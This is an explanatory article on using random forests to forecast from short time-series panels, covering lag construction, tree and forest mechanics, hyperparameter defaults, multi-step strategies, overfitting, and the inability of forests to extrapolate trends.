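# Random forests for forecasting from small time-series panels

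## Random forests, panels and classical forecasts

A random forest predicts a number by averaging the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a randomly altered version of the same data. Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001, and researchers in fields from ecology to bioinformatics have used it since. Forecasters apply it to panels, which are data that follow several units (countries, firms, products, regions) over several periods. Many of these panels are short. A firm may have only six years of quarterly figures for each of its competitors, and a statistical office that changed its definitions ten years ago may have only ten years of comparable figures. Classical forecasting methods, some of which estimate only one or two numbers from the data, suit such short histories well, so a forest is worth using only if it forecasts better than they do.

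### From a series to a table of rows

Forest software takes a table with one row per case, one column per predictor and one column for the outcome. A time series has no such columns, so the forecaster makes them from the series' past values. An earlier value used as a predictor is called a lag. Martínez and Frías (2026), in *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees*, illustrate this with a series of eight values, t1 to t8, and three lags.

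| Lag 3 | Lag 2 | Lag 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 |
| t2 | t3 | t4 | t5 |
| t3 | t4 | t5 | t6 |
| t4 | t5 | t6 | t7 |
| t5 | t6 | t7 | t8 |

Eight values give only five rows, because the first three values do not have three earlier values to use as inputs. To forecast the ninth value, the forecaster gives the trained model t6, t7 and t8.

A panel is handled the same way, one unit at a time. For example, a panel might contain 24 quarters of sales for each of 12 retail chains. Each row has one chain's sales in one quarter as the outcome and the same chain's sales in the previous four quarters, a full year, as predictors. The first four quarters of each chain serve only as lags, which leaves 20 rows per chain and 240 rows once the 12 tables are stacked. The forecaster can add other predictors, such as local unemployment, as long as the figures were available when the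 forecast was due.

Four lags are a natural choice for quarterly data. Martínez and Frías construct a series that equals 5 in the first three quarters of every year and 10 in the fourth. Lag 1 is nearly useless for predicting this series because a 5 can be followed by either a 5 or a 10, but lag 4 predicts every value correctly. On 24,000 real quarterly series from the M4 forecasting competition, using four lags instead of one cut the average scaled error of a single tree by 15%.

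### Growing one tree

Morgan and Sonquist first proposed decision trees in 1963, for survey data, according to the history in *Understanding Random Forests* (Louppe, 2014). Most forests use the version from a 1984 book by Breiman and colleagues. A regression tree sorts rows into groups with yes-or-no questions about the predictors, such as "were last quarter's sales below 13?" For a new row, it predicts the average outcome of the group where that row lands.

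The algorithm starts with all the rows in one group. It goes through every predictor and every possible cut point, and works out how much each cut would reduce the squared error if each side predicted its own average. It keeps the best cut and then does the same inside each of the two new groups. Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, write the gain from a cut as the variance of the outcomes before it minus the variance that remains within the two sides. A little algebra turns this into

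$$\text{gain} = \frac{n_L\, n_R}{n^2}\,(\bar y_L - \bar y_R)^2$$

where n is the number of rows in the group, n_L and n_R are the numbers on each side of the cut, and the two barred terms are the average outcomes on each side. A cut scores well when the averages lie far apart and neither side is tiny.

Another artificial series from Martínez and Frías has values of about 10, 20, 5 and 15 in the four quarters of every year. If the values are rounded to those levels and lag 1 is the only predictor, a 10 is always followed by a 20, a 20 by a 5, a 5 by a 15 and a 15 by a 10. The outcomes have a variance of 31.25. Splitting between lag values of 5 and 10 reduces the variance by only 2.1, and splitting between 15 and 20 reduces it by 18.75. Splitting between 10 and 15 reduces it most, by 25, and this is the first split in their fitted tree, at 13. After one more split on each side, the tree predicts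 15 when lag 1 is below 7.5, 20 when it is between 7.5 and 13, 10 when it is between 13 and 17, and 4.9 when it is above 17.

This procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split available and never revisits it. Finding the smallest tree that best fits the data is NP-complete, so it has no known fast method. Louppe cites a 1995 experiment in which looking several splits ahead took more computation and did not produce significantly better trees.

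A tree stops splitting when its groups become small, and the forecaster sets how small with the minimum node size. Each prediction is an average of past outcomes, so a tree cannot forecast a value outside the range of its training data, which is an important limitation for series that grow. Deep trees are also unstable, because changing a few rows can move the first split and every split below it.

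### From one tree to a forest

Breiman addressed the instability by growing many trees and averaging their predictions, with two sources of randomness to make the trees differ. The steps for the retail panel are as follows.

1. Draw 240 rows at random, with replacement, from the 240 available. This is the bootstrap sample. Some rows enter it two or three times, and about 37% do not enter at all (these out-of-bag rows later provide an error estimate).
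2. Grow a tree on the sample. At each split, first pick mtry of the predictors at random, and search for the best cut among those only.
3. Repeat until there are B trees, and forecast with their plain average:

$$\hat y(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} T_b(x)$$

where T_b(x) is the prediction of tree b for a row with predictors x.

Without the random choice of predictors, a random forest is bagging (bootstrap aggregating), which Breiman published in 1996. Bagging works less well when one predictor dominates, as last quarter's sales often do. Nearly every tree then starts with the same split and makes much the same mistakes, which averaging does little to reduce. Keeping the dominant predictor out of some splits makes the trees differ more, but it also makes each tree less accurate. Probst, Wright and Boulesteix (2018) review the evidence in *Hyperparameters and Tuning Strategies for Random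 Forest* and recommend a low mtry when many predictors carry some information and a high one when only a few out of many do.

The same review lists the typical defaults for regression as 500 or 1,000 trees, an mtry of one third of the predictors, and a minimum node size of 5, but defaults in actual software vary more than that. The settings below come from the developers' documentation for three widely used packages: the R Project's *Classification and Regression with Random Forest* and *Ranger*, and scikit-learn's *RandomForestRegressor*.

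| Default for regression | randomForest (R) | ranger (R) | scikit-learn (Python) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trees | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| mtry, with p predictors | p/3, rounded down, at least 1 | square root of p, rounded down | all p |
| mtry with four lags | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Minimum node size | 5 | 5 | 2 |

"A random forest with default settings" on four lags can mean any of three rather different models, depending on the default value of mtry. With an mtry of 1, each split uses a randomly chosen lag, and only the cut point is fitted to the data. With an mtry of 4, every split considers all four lags, so the method is bagging.

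Older evidence suggests that an mtry of 1 is the setting most likely to do badly. The experiments in *Random Forests* (2008) covered three real and three simulated regression problems with many more rows than predictors. Error was highest at an mtry of 1 on all but one of them, and forests did no better than bagging. Ten years later, Probst and colleagues concluded that the best value depends on how many of the predictors matter, so the 2008 result does not support bagging in general. It is still a good reason to try 2, 3 and 4 on a four-lag panel before accepting 1.

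The other two settings, the number of trees and the minimum node size, generally need less thought. Probst and Boulesteix proved in 2017 that, for squared error, adding trees never makes a forest worse. Most of the improvement tends to come within the first 100 trees. The minimum node size limits which groups the algorithm may split, not how small the resulting groups may be, so a setting of 5 can still produce final groups of one or two rows. With scikit-learn's default, trees grow until most final groups hold a single row or identical outcomes.

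### Forecasting more than one period ahead

A retailer that signs leases and orders stock needs forecasts for several quarters. The horizon is the number of periods ahead being forecast, and there are two common ways to forecast more than one period ahead.

A recursive forecast uses one model, trained to predict one step ahead, and feeds each forecast back in as if it were an observation. In the eight-value example, the model turns (t6, t7, t8) into the forecast f1, then (t7, t8, f1) into f2, then (t8, f1, f2) into f3. At the fourth step, all three inputs (f1, f2 and f3) are forecasts. If the rows also contain unemployment or prices, the forecaster has to forecast those too.

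Direct forecasting means training a separate model for each horizon. Masini, Medeiros and Mendes (2021), in *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting*, write it as

$$Y_{t+h} = f_h(X_t) + U_{t+h}$$

with a different function f_h for every horizon h, X_t for the predictors available at the time and U for the error. For two steps ahead, the row with t1, t2 and t3 gets t5 as its outcome instead of t4. Forecasts never serve as inputs, but rows disappear from the end of the table. The eight-value series has five rows at a horizon of one and two rows at a horizon of four. In the retail panel the count drops from 240 to 204.

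Green, Day and colleagues (2025) show in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* that recursive forecasts do not always have more bias and less variance than direct ones, as forecasters have long assumed. With a linear model on two lags, iterating a suitable one-step equation can reproduce any direct two-step equation, so neither approach has a built-in bias that the other lacks. With nonlinear models, the difference can go either way. They also trained small neural networks 50 times on a standard benchmark series to forecast two steps ahead, and the recursive version had lower error but higher variance. Their variance formula assumes a smooth model, so it does not carry over to forests, whose predictions jump from one group average to the next.

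Noise may matter as much as the type of model. In simulations in *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues, 2026), direct neural-network forecasts had high variance because each horizon had its own parameters to estimate, and that variance rose quickly with noise. On a linear process at the highest noise level, plain recursion had a lower total error than the paper's proposed method. None of this settles which strategy to use for a forest on 240 rows. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) recommends choosing the strategy like any other part of the model, by comparing candidates. It also describes hybrids, in which a direct model corrects the errors of a recursive one.

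### Why 240 rows are fewer than they look

The retail panel has 240 rows, but its outcomes come from only 20 quarters. If consumers cut their spending in one of those quarters, all 12 chains suffer together. This common shock affects 12 rows but is a single event, so a panel that includes only one recession contains very little information about recessions in general.

The rows also overlap in time. Each sales figure from quarter 5 to quarter 20 appears five times in the table, once as an outcome and four times as a lag. Sales are also persistent, meaning that a chain's strong quarter is usually followed by another, so neighbouring rows nearly repeat each other.

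Noise is another problem. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the rest. At a ratio of 0.25, even a perfect model would leave 80% of the variance unexplained, and a tree with small final groups can easily fit that noise as if it were a pattern. Relationships can also change over time. If half the chains moved much of their trade online in the third year, their early rows describe businesses that no longer operate that way, but dropping those rows from a six-year panel leaves much less data for training.

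Mathematical theory offers limited help here. Biau and Scornet assume independent rows, and Masini and colleagues note that most results on forests do too. They cite one exception, a 2020 proof by Davis and Nielsen that a large class of forests is consistent for nonlinear autoregressive processes. Consistency means that the forecasts approach the best possible ones as the series grows without limit, so it offers little assurance with only 20 quarters. For time series, Masini and colleagues also replace the ordinary bootstrap with a block bootstrap, which draws runs of consecutive periods to keep neighbouring rows together.

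Short series also make it hard to choose settings. Martínez and Frías point out that a small validation set, the data held back for comparing settings, may give a poor estimate of accuracy. This is part of their case for forests, which tend to work tolerably well without tuning.

### The methods that forests compete with

An autoregression predicts the next value as a constant plus a weighted sum of the lags. With four lags, it has five numbers to estimate, usually by least squares. The forecaster can fit it to each chain separately, on 20 rows, or to all the chains at once. When the true relationship is close to a straight line, an autoregression needs far less data than a tree, which has to approximate the line with steps.

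An ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model usually first replaces the series with its changes from one period to the next, which removes a steady trend. It then predicts those changes from their own lags and the model's recent forecast errors. Software such as R's auto.arima function picks the number of terms automatically.

Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the current level of the series and updates it with each new observation. MathWorld's *Exponential Smoothing* gives the simplest version as

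$$l_t = \alpha x_t + (1-\alpha)\, l_{t-1}$$

where x_t is the newest value, l_t is the updated level and α lies between 0 and 1. The forecast is the latest level. With α at 0.3, the newest observation has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21 and the one before that 0.147. Fuller versions keep similar running estimates of the trend and the seasonal pattern.

Ridge regression is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. It minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, where the forecaster chooses λ. The penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero without setting any exactly to zero, which adds a little bias but reduces variance. Hoerl and Kennard proposed it in 1970 for predictors that are highly correlated, as the lags of a persistent series are.

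Gradient boosting also combines trees but grows them in sequence. It starts from the overall average, fits a small tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree's prediction, and repeats. Masini and colleagues recommend a fraction between 0.1 and 0.2. Unlike a forest, a boosted model will eventually overfit if the forecaster keeps adding trees, so it needs a stopping rule. Martínez and Frías left boosting out of their automatic system because it requires precise tuning.

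### Measuring accuracy

Most economic studies report the relative RMSE. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared forecast error, and the relative version divides the model's figure by a benchmark's:

$$\text{relative RMSE} = \frac{\text{RMSE of the model}}{\text{RMSE of the benchmark}}$$

If a forest has an RMSE of 4.5 million and an autoregression has an RMSE of 5 million on the same quarters, the relative RMSE is 0.90 and the forest did better. That 10% improvement means little if the autoregression was badly chosen. RMSE also gives large errors more weight because it squares them, so when a forecaster pools the errors of 12 chains measured in money, the largest chain can determine the result.

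The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, avoids that problem. Hyndman and Koehler introduced it in 2006, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. It divides the average absolute error of the forecasts by the average absolute error of a naive forecast on the training data:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} |y_{T+h} - \hat y_{T+h}|}{\frac{1}{T-f}\sum_{t=f+1}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-f}|}$$

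Here T is the length of the training series, H is the number of periods in the forecast, and f is the number of periods in a year. The naive forecast repeats the value from one year earlier, so for quarterly data, where f is 4, it repeats the same quarter of the previous year. If a chain's sales differ by an average of 4 million from the same quarter a year before, and a model misses by an average of 3 million, the model's MASE is 0.75. The units cancel, so scores for large and small chains can be averaged together.

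MASE divides a method's forecast error by the naive forecast's short-range error on past data, so a value above 1 does not mean that the naive forecast would have done better over the test period. When Martínez and Frías tested forecasts up to six years ahead on 23,000 annual M4 series, every method scored above 3. The random forest, after an adjustment for trends, had the lowest error at 3.17, against 3.40 for ARIMA and 3.44 for exponential smoothing. On the 24,000 quarterly series the order reversed, with exponential smoothing at 1.161, ARIMA at 1.165 and the forest at 1.203. Martínez and Frías grew a separate forest for each series, so no forest could learn from the other series, as one trained on all 12 retail chains could.

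## How averaging limits overfitting, and where it stops

A model overfits when it fits the noise in its training data and forecasts worse as a result. Random forests nearly always do much better on their training data than on new data. This gap is the usual warning sign of overfitting, but random forests often forecast well despite it.

*To Bag is to Prune* (Goulet Coulombe, 2020) compares a forest with an autoregression on US quarterly data, using about 150 quarters for training and later quarters up to 2014 for testing. It reports R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average outcome, and negative for anything worse. For GDP growth two quarters ahead, an autoregression with two lags had an R² of 0.06 on the training data and 0.17 on the test data. The forest had 0.89 and 0.16. The forest fitted the training data much more closely than the autoregression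 did, but the two forecast about equally well.

### Why forests fit their training data so closely

Suppose that every tree grows until each final group holds a single training row. Any given row enters about 63.2% of the bootstrap samples. The trees grown on those samples put the row in a group of its own and return its exact outcome. The other 36.8% of trees grew without the row, and the average of their predictions is the row's out-of-bag prediction. The forest's fitted value is the average over all the trees:

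$$\hat y_i = 0.632\, y_i + 0.368\, \hat y_i^{\,\text{OOB}}$$

Subtracting this from the actual outcome gives the training error:

$$y_i - \hat y_i = 0.368\,(y_i - \hat y_i^{\,\text{OOB}})$$

If a retail chain sold 50 million in some quarter and its out-of-bag prediction was 40 million, the fitted value is 46.3 million. The error falls from 10 million to 3.7 million only because most of the trees were trained on that quarter's sales. Since the error is multiplied by 0.368, the mean squared error on the training data is about 0.368², or 0.135, times the out-of-bag mean squared error.

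If the outcomes are pure noise, unrelated to any predictor, the best possible prediction is the overall average, and its mean squared error equals the variance of the outcomes. A forest that predicted this average for its out-of-bag rows would still have a training R² of 1 − 0.135, or about 0.86. An actual forest's out-of-bag predictions scatter around the average, so its training R² would be slightly lower.

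The formula fits Goulet Coulombe's results fairly well. With the test R² of 0.16 for GDP growth in place of the out-of-bag figure, it gives a training R² of 0.89, the same as the actual value. For a data set about forest fires, with a test R² of −0.11, it gives 0.85, and the actual training R² was 0.81. Default forests usually stop splitting a little before they reach single rows, which makes the formula less accurate. The match is worse for inflation one quarter ahead (0.92 from the formula, 0.97 actual), because errors in the test years need not resemble errors in the training years.

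The training fit also depends heavily on how many rows each tree is trained on. If each tree is trained on a fraction s of the rows, drawn without replacement, the training R² on pure noise is about 1 − (1 − s)². That is 0.51 when s is 0.3 and 0.99 when s is 0.9. A training R² of 0.9 is therefore no evidence that a forest can forecast. Training errors also understate how uncertain a forecast is, because they are only about 37% as large as the out-of-bag errors.

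### What more trees can and cannot do

Averaging helps because the trees make partly different mistakes. Let σ² be the variance of one tree's forecast for a particular row, meaning how much the forecast would vary if the forecaster could collect new training data and grow the tree again. Let ρ be the correlation between the forecasts of any two trees. The variance of an average of B trees combines B variances and B(B − 1) covariances, all divided by B²:

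$$\frac{B\sigma^2 + B(B-1)\rho\sigma^2}{B^2} = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{B}$$

For example, if a single tree's sales forecast has a standard deviation of 2 million, σ² is 4.

| Number of trees | Forest variance if ρ = 0.3 | Forest variance if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 2.56 |
| 100 | 1.23 | 2.42 |
| 500 | 1.21 | 2.40 |
| No limit | 1.20 | 2.40 |

Going from 100 trees to 500 hardly changes a forest's variance. Adding trees cannot lower the variance below ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between trees and σ² is the variance of a single tree. Averaging does not reduce bias either, because a forest has the same bias as any one of its trees (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025, *When do Random Forests work?*).

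Adding trees does not cause overfitting because a random forest, unlike boosting, grows each tree independently of the others. Each new tree is another draw from the same random process and makes the average more stable.

Some researchers have treated extra trees as extra complexity. Belkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that forests show "double descent", in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. They deepened a single tree until it fitted the training data perfectly, then added more trees. Goulet Coulombe objected that the second fall comes from averaging. Zhou and Mentch (2021), in *Trees, Forests, Chickens, and Eggs*, made the same objection and showed that the fall also occurs with shallow trees, which are far from fitting the training data perfectly.

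Lowering mtry can reduce the floor, but it can also increase bias. Suppose it cuts ρ from 0.6 to 0.4 but raises σ² from 4 to 5. The floor drops from 2.4 to 2.0, so the forest improves only if its squared bias rises by less than 0.4. In the simulations by Revelas and colleagues, choosing predictors at random reduced the forest's variance at every noise level and, with one exception, increased its squared bias.

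### Pruning without a stopping rule

A single tree that isolates every row predicts badly, so forecasters normally prune it by removing its lower splits. The variance formula does not explain why such deep trees do so little harm in a forest. Goulet Coulombe argues that a forest in effect prunes itself when it predicts new rows.

1. Because the algorithm is greedy, useless splits at the bottom of a tree cannot damage good ones at the top. Linear regression lacks this protection, because useless predictors make all of its coefficients less precise.
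2. After enough good splits, the rows left in a group differ only by noise. The best forecast for a new row in that group is the group's average.
3. A fully grown tree keeps splitting anyway. It gives the new row the outcome of a single row from the group, and the tree's random draws determine which one.
4. If every row in the group is equally likely to supply that outcome, the average over many trees is the group's average. The forest then predicts what a tree that had stopped at the right point would have predicted.

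For instance, if the group contains outcomes of 8, 9, 11 and 12, each tree predicts one of those numbers and the forest predicts 10. This averaging works only for new rows. For a training row, most trees return the row's own outcome, which is why the training fit stays so high.

The fourth step requires what Goulet Coulombe calls perfect randomisation. Ideally, every tree would come from a fresh sample of the population, but an actual forest resamples the same table. Suppose the new row's lags are almost identical to those of the row with an outcome of 12, so that 70% of the trees return 12 and 10% return each of the other outcomes. The forecast is then 11.2 instead of 10, and its variance is 52% of the noise variance, compared with 25% under equal weights.

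Goulet Coulombe compared forests with an ideal version, in which every tree is trained on a separate new sample. The forests used bootstrapping and random predictors. The comparison covered five kinds of simulated data, with 400 training rows and signal-to-noise ratios of 4 and 1. At a ratio of 4, the forest's accuracy rose and levelled off in parallel with the ideal version's as the trees grew deeper, and it never fell, while a single tree's accuracy eventually did. The rows were independent, so the experiment did not include the shocks that the series in a panel share.

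Goulet Coulombe conjectures that the forest prunes a hidden "true" tree that nobody could grow directly from a small sample. Forests usually beat even the best-pruned single tree, so they must be doing more than pruning that tree. Goulet Coulombe suggests that small errors accumulate down a single tree, as they do in recursive forecasts, because each split takes the previous one as given although it is only an estimate. Averaging over many resampled trees reduces the effect of these errors. Goulet Coulombe acknowledges that the simulations cannot confirm or refute this part of the argument.

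### Randomness as a form of shrinkage

Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, focus instead on the random choice of predictors. They argue that it makes a forest less flexible, much as the penalty does in ridge regression. Their measure of flexibility is the model's degrees of freedom:

$$\text{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Cov}(\hat y_i, y_i)$$

Here σ_ε² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of rows. Degrees of freedom measure how strongly the fitted values follow the training outcomes. A linear regression with five coefficients has five degrees of freedom, while a model that reproduces every outcome exactly has n.

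In simulations with four datasets, Mentch and Zhou capped the number of leaves per tree and varied mtry from 10% of the predictors to all of them. Degrees of freedom increased with both. They then looked for the mtry with the lowest test error at ten signal-to-noise ratios between 0.05 and 6, using 50 or 500 training rows and repeating each experiment 500 times. The best mtry rose with the signal-to-noise ratio at both sample sizes, whether the relationship was linear or nonlinear. The results with 50 rows are especially relevant to short panels.

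In an experiment that added artificial noise to 15 real data sets, forests with mtry set to one third of the predictors generally performed better relative to bagging as the noise increased.

In linear models, choosing predictors at random can act like a penalty. If a forecaster averages many regressions, each on m of p uncorrelated predictors chosen at random, every coefficient shrinks to m/p of its full-regression value. With two predictors out of four, the coefficients halve. Ridge regression with a penalty of (p − m)/m has the same effect. Mentch and Zhou proved this for linear regressions but rely on simulations for forests.

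The degrees-of-freedom account does not explain the effect of mtry when trees are fully grown. In the fitted-value formula above, each row's own outcome then has a weight of 0.632 whatever the value of mtry. If the noise is independent across rows, the out-of-bag part is unrelated to the noise in that outcome, so the forest has about 0.632n degrees of freedom, or about 152 for the retail panel's 240 rows. Degrees of freedom can vary with mtry only when trees stop earlier, as they did in the experiments. The finding that noisier data call for a lower mtry comes from test errors, so it does not depend on this measure.

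Later studies agree that noise matters but found that other factors do too. Liu and Mazumder (2024) argue in *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance* that bagging can miss narrow jumps in a relationship that a forest captures, because the random choice of predictors sometimes excludes stronger competing predictors. That would let forests outperform bagging even when the data contain little noise. Revelas and colleagues found that choosing predictors at random also tends to help when the predictors are correlated with one another, as lags often are. They warn that researchers define bias and variance differently, so the same improvement can count as lower bias under one definition and lower variance under another.

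### The interpolation account

Wyner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that forests work because they interpolate, meaning they fit every training point exactly. In their view, each deep tree confines a noisy point's influence to a tiny region around it, and averaging smooths out what remains. They called forests "self-averaging interpolators" and suggested that real data often contain little noise.

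Mentch and Zhou object that an ordinary regression forest does not interpolate. Their example has 11 points, with an outcome of 1 for the middle point and 0 for the rest. With 11 rows, each row enters about 65% of the bootstrap samples, so a bagged forest of fully grown trees predicts about 0.65 for the middle point instead of 1. Wyner and colleagues were writing about classification, where the trees vote and a row gets its own label back if a majority of them predict it.

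The explanation applies equally to bagging, so it cannot show why choosing predictors at random would help. Mentch and Zhou also found that forests' advantage over bagging grows as noise increases, whereas it should shrink if forests needed nearly noise-free data.

For short panels, the pruning argument is the most useful guide to how deep trees can be, and the simulations on mtry are the best guide to how much randomness to add. A regression forest doesn't need to fit its training data perfectly, and normally it doesn't.

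### Forests against least squares on 250 to 1,000 rows

None of this guarantees that a forest will beat a simple regression. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026), which is mainly about a new forecasting method, also compares forests with ordinary least squares on simulated data. Each data set had six predictors, with 250, 500 or 1,000 training rows and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5, 1 or 2. The table gives the average R² on 1,000 new rows over ten repetitions for three of the study's eight relationships.

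| True relationship | Training rows | Least squares, ratio 0.5 | Forest, ratio 0.5 | Least squares, ratio 2 | Forest, ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 250 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Linear | 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Partly linear | 250 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Partly linear | 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Sine and logarithm | 250 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
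| Sine and logarithm | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5, even a perfect model would have an R² of about 0.33. When the true relationship was linear, least squares came close to that limit with 250 rows. The forest reached 0.25, and even with 1,000 rows it did worse than least squares with 250. When the outcome depended on a sine wave and a logarithm, least squares explained none of the variance, and the forest achieved about a third of the maximum possible R².

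With 250 rows and a ratio of 0.5, least squares and the forest each did better on four of the eight relationships. With 1,000 rows and a ratio of 2, the forest did better on seven. A noisy 240-row panel is much closer to the first setting, and its rows are less informative than the simulation's independent rows. Averaging kept the forest from failing badly on any of the eight relationships, but on small, noisy samples a good guess about the shape of the relationship helped more.

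### Trees that are too deep for the noise

Self-pruning was not enough on the forest-fire data. A single pruned tree had a test R² of 0.00, while the default forest had −0.11, so the forest did worse than predicting the average outcome every time. The forest's deep trees had fitted noise that averaging did not fully remove.

Leo Breiman proposed pruned trees for bagging in 1996, but in 2001 he recommended growing a forest's trees to their maximum size. Zhou and Mentch concluded in 2021 that shallow trees help when the signal-to-noise ratio is very low and make little difference when it is moderate or high. This partly reconciles their results with Goulet Coulombe's simulations, which did not test ratios below 1.

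Duroux and Scornet (2016), in *Impact of subsampling and pruning on random forests*, derived a limit on the error of a simplified forest that splits groups at their medians. With k levels of splits, n independent rows and d predictors, the expected squared error is at most

$$2\sigma_\varepsilon^2\,\frac{2^k}{n} + C\left(1-\frac{3}{4d}\right)^k$$

where C depends on the number of predictors and on how steeply the outcome can change with them. The first part comes from noise and doubles with every extra level. For 240 rows, it is about 7% of the noise variance with three levels and 27% with five. The second part, which comes from treating each group as uniform, shrinks by about 19% per level when there are four predictors. More noise therefore favours shallower trees.

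In most software, the minimum node size controls this trade-off. Raising it makes each prediction an average of more rows, which reduces variance but can blur real differences between those rows. In Duroux and Scornet's experiments on eight simulated data sets, forests with a well-chosen limit on the number of final groups performed about as well as default forests, or better. On one of those data sets, the best limit was between 25% and 30% of the number of rows, so a table twice as large could support about twice as many groups.

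On a noisy panel, a forecaster could reasonably try minimum node sizes of 10, 20 and 40 as well as the default of 5, though comparing many settings on the same few quarters is another way to overfit. A single minimum may not suit the whole panel if sales are much more erratic at some chains than at others. *Alpha-Trimming* (2024) describes a way to prune trees more heavily where the data are noisier.

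### Too many irrelevant predictors

Choosing predictors at random works badly when most of the candidates are useless. Suppose a forecaster adds 36 irrelevant columns to four useful lags. The default mtry in R's randomForest package is then 13, and about 19% of splits have no useful lag to choose from. The default in ranger is 6, which raises the share to 51%. Splits on irrelevant columns leave fewer rows for later splits without separating high outcomes from low ones.

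Raising mtry gives each split a better chance of including a useful predictor. Revelas and colleagues found that irrelevant predictors increased bias for both forests and bagging, and that bagging tended to outperform forests when there were many of them. When the predictors were also correlated, forests again did better.

Mentch and Hooker (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, describe experiments in which adding pure noise predictors made forests and bagging more accurate, particularly at low signal-to-noise ratios. The extra predictors probably help by adding randomness and shrinking the predictions, as a lower mtry can. Better accuracy after adding a predictor therefore does not show that the predictor is related to the outcome.

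### Related rows and similar trees

Common shocks raise the correlation between trees, and ordinary bootstrapping barely reduces this effect. Each quarter in the retail panel supplies 12 of the 240 rows. The chance that a bootstrap sample misses all 12 is 0.95 to the power of 240, or about 1 in 220,000. If consumers cut spending in one quarter, practically every tree is trained on some of the affected rows.

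This also undermines the pruning argument, which depends on noise cancelling within a group. If all four rows in a group come from a quarter in which a shock reduced sales by 3 million, their average is 3 million too low, no matter how evenly the trees sample them.

Giving each tree a smaller fraction of the rows reduces the overlap between the trees' samples. Two samples of 63% of the panel, drawn without replacement, have about 96 rows in common, while two samples of 30% share about 22. Mentch and Hooker note that samples must still be large enough to grow reasonably accurate trees. The best fraction varies. Duroux and Scornet got low errors with 90% of the rows, probably because their data had little noise, and the pattern was less clear when they added more noise.

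Sampling a smaller fraction of the rows does much less to limit overfitting to common shocks. Even a sample of 30% of the rows has only about a 1% chance of missing a given quarter. Drawing whole quarters with replacement, instead of individual rows, leaves any given quarter out of about 36% of the samples. The trees are then trained on different sets of shocks, but each learns from only about 13 distinct quarters.

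## Trends and linear relationships

Averaging makes a forest less sensitive to noise, but it also keeps every forecast within the range of the training data. Sales, wages and prices usually grow, so a forest trained on their past levels will tend to forecast too low. Forecasters can largely solve this by transforming the data before training. Forests also need many rows to reproduce a straight-line relationship, which forecasters usually correct by adding a linear model.

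### The forecast as a weighted average

If a new row lands in a final group of four training rows, each of the four has a weight of a quarter in that tree's forecast and every other row has a weight of zero. The forest averages these weights over its B trees:

$$\hat y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\, y_i, \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{c_{ib}(x)}{\sum_{j} c_{jb}(x)}$$

Here c_ib(x) is the number of times row i occurs in the final group that the new row reaches in tree b. *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions* (2023) uses this count, which can exceed one because bootstrap samples repeat rows. Each tree's weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the same is true of their averages across trees.

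Suppose that a forest has three trees. A new row lands in a leaf with training outcomes of 40 and 50 in the first tree, 50 alone in the second, and 50, 60 and 70 in the third. The trees forecast 45, 50 and 60, and the forest forecasts their average, 51.7. In that average, the outcome of 50 has a weight of 11/18, 40 has 3/18, and 60 and 70 have 2/18 each.

The weights show which past cases a forecast depends on. Koster and Krüger (2024), in *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts*, trained a forest on a German survey panel from 2015 to 2018 and forecast salaries for 2019. For one 47-year-old man in finance, the forest put weight on 171 past rows and forecast €84,705; his actual salary was €83,279. Five rows had 47% of the weight, and three of those were from the same man in earlier years. His education and industry had barely changed, so his own past rows were among the most similar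 available.

In economic data, each weight belongs to a known historical period. *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts* (Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber, 2024) examines forecasts of US inflation for the third quarter of 2020 from a forest and several other models. The pandemic had no close precedent in the data, and the models put disproportionate weight on the Great Recession, especially late 2008, when oil prices had also fallen sharply. All of them forecast inflation below the actual 4.5%, some as low as −5%.

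### Why a forest cannot follow a trend

If every outcome in the weighted average were replaced by the largest one, the total could only rise, and it would then equal that largest outcome. The same argument works in reverse for the smallest. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, write the result as

$$\min_i y_i \;\le\; \hat y(x) \;\le\; \max_i y_i$$

Martínez and Frías illustrate the problem with the series 1, 2, 3, ..., 10. With three lags, the series gives seven rows, with outcomes from 4 to 10. By default, their software does not split a group of fewer than 20 rows, so a single tree forecasts the average outcome, 7, for every future period.

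A forest of fully grown trees does better, but it still misses the trend. The next row has lags of 8, 9 and 10, which are above every cut point in every tree. Each tree therefore returns the highest outcome in its bootstrap sample. About 66% of samples contain the row with an outcome of 10, another 24.5% miss it but contain the 9, and so on:

$$0.660 \times 10 + 0.245 \times 9 + 0.075 \times 8 + 0.017 \times 7 + 0.003 \times 6 \approx 9.54$$

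The forecast, 9.54, is lower than the latest observation. Like that observation, it is above every cut point, so feeding it back in as a lag produces the same forecast. The forest therefore forecasts 9.54 in every later period, while the series rises to 11, 12, 13 and 14.

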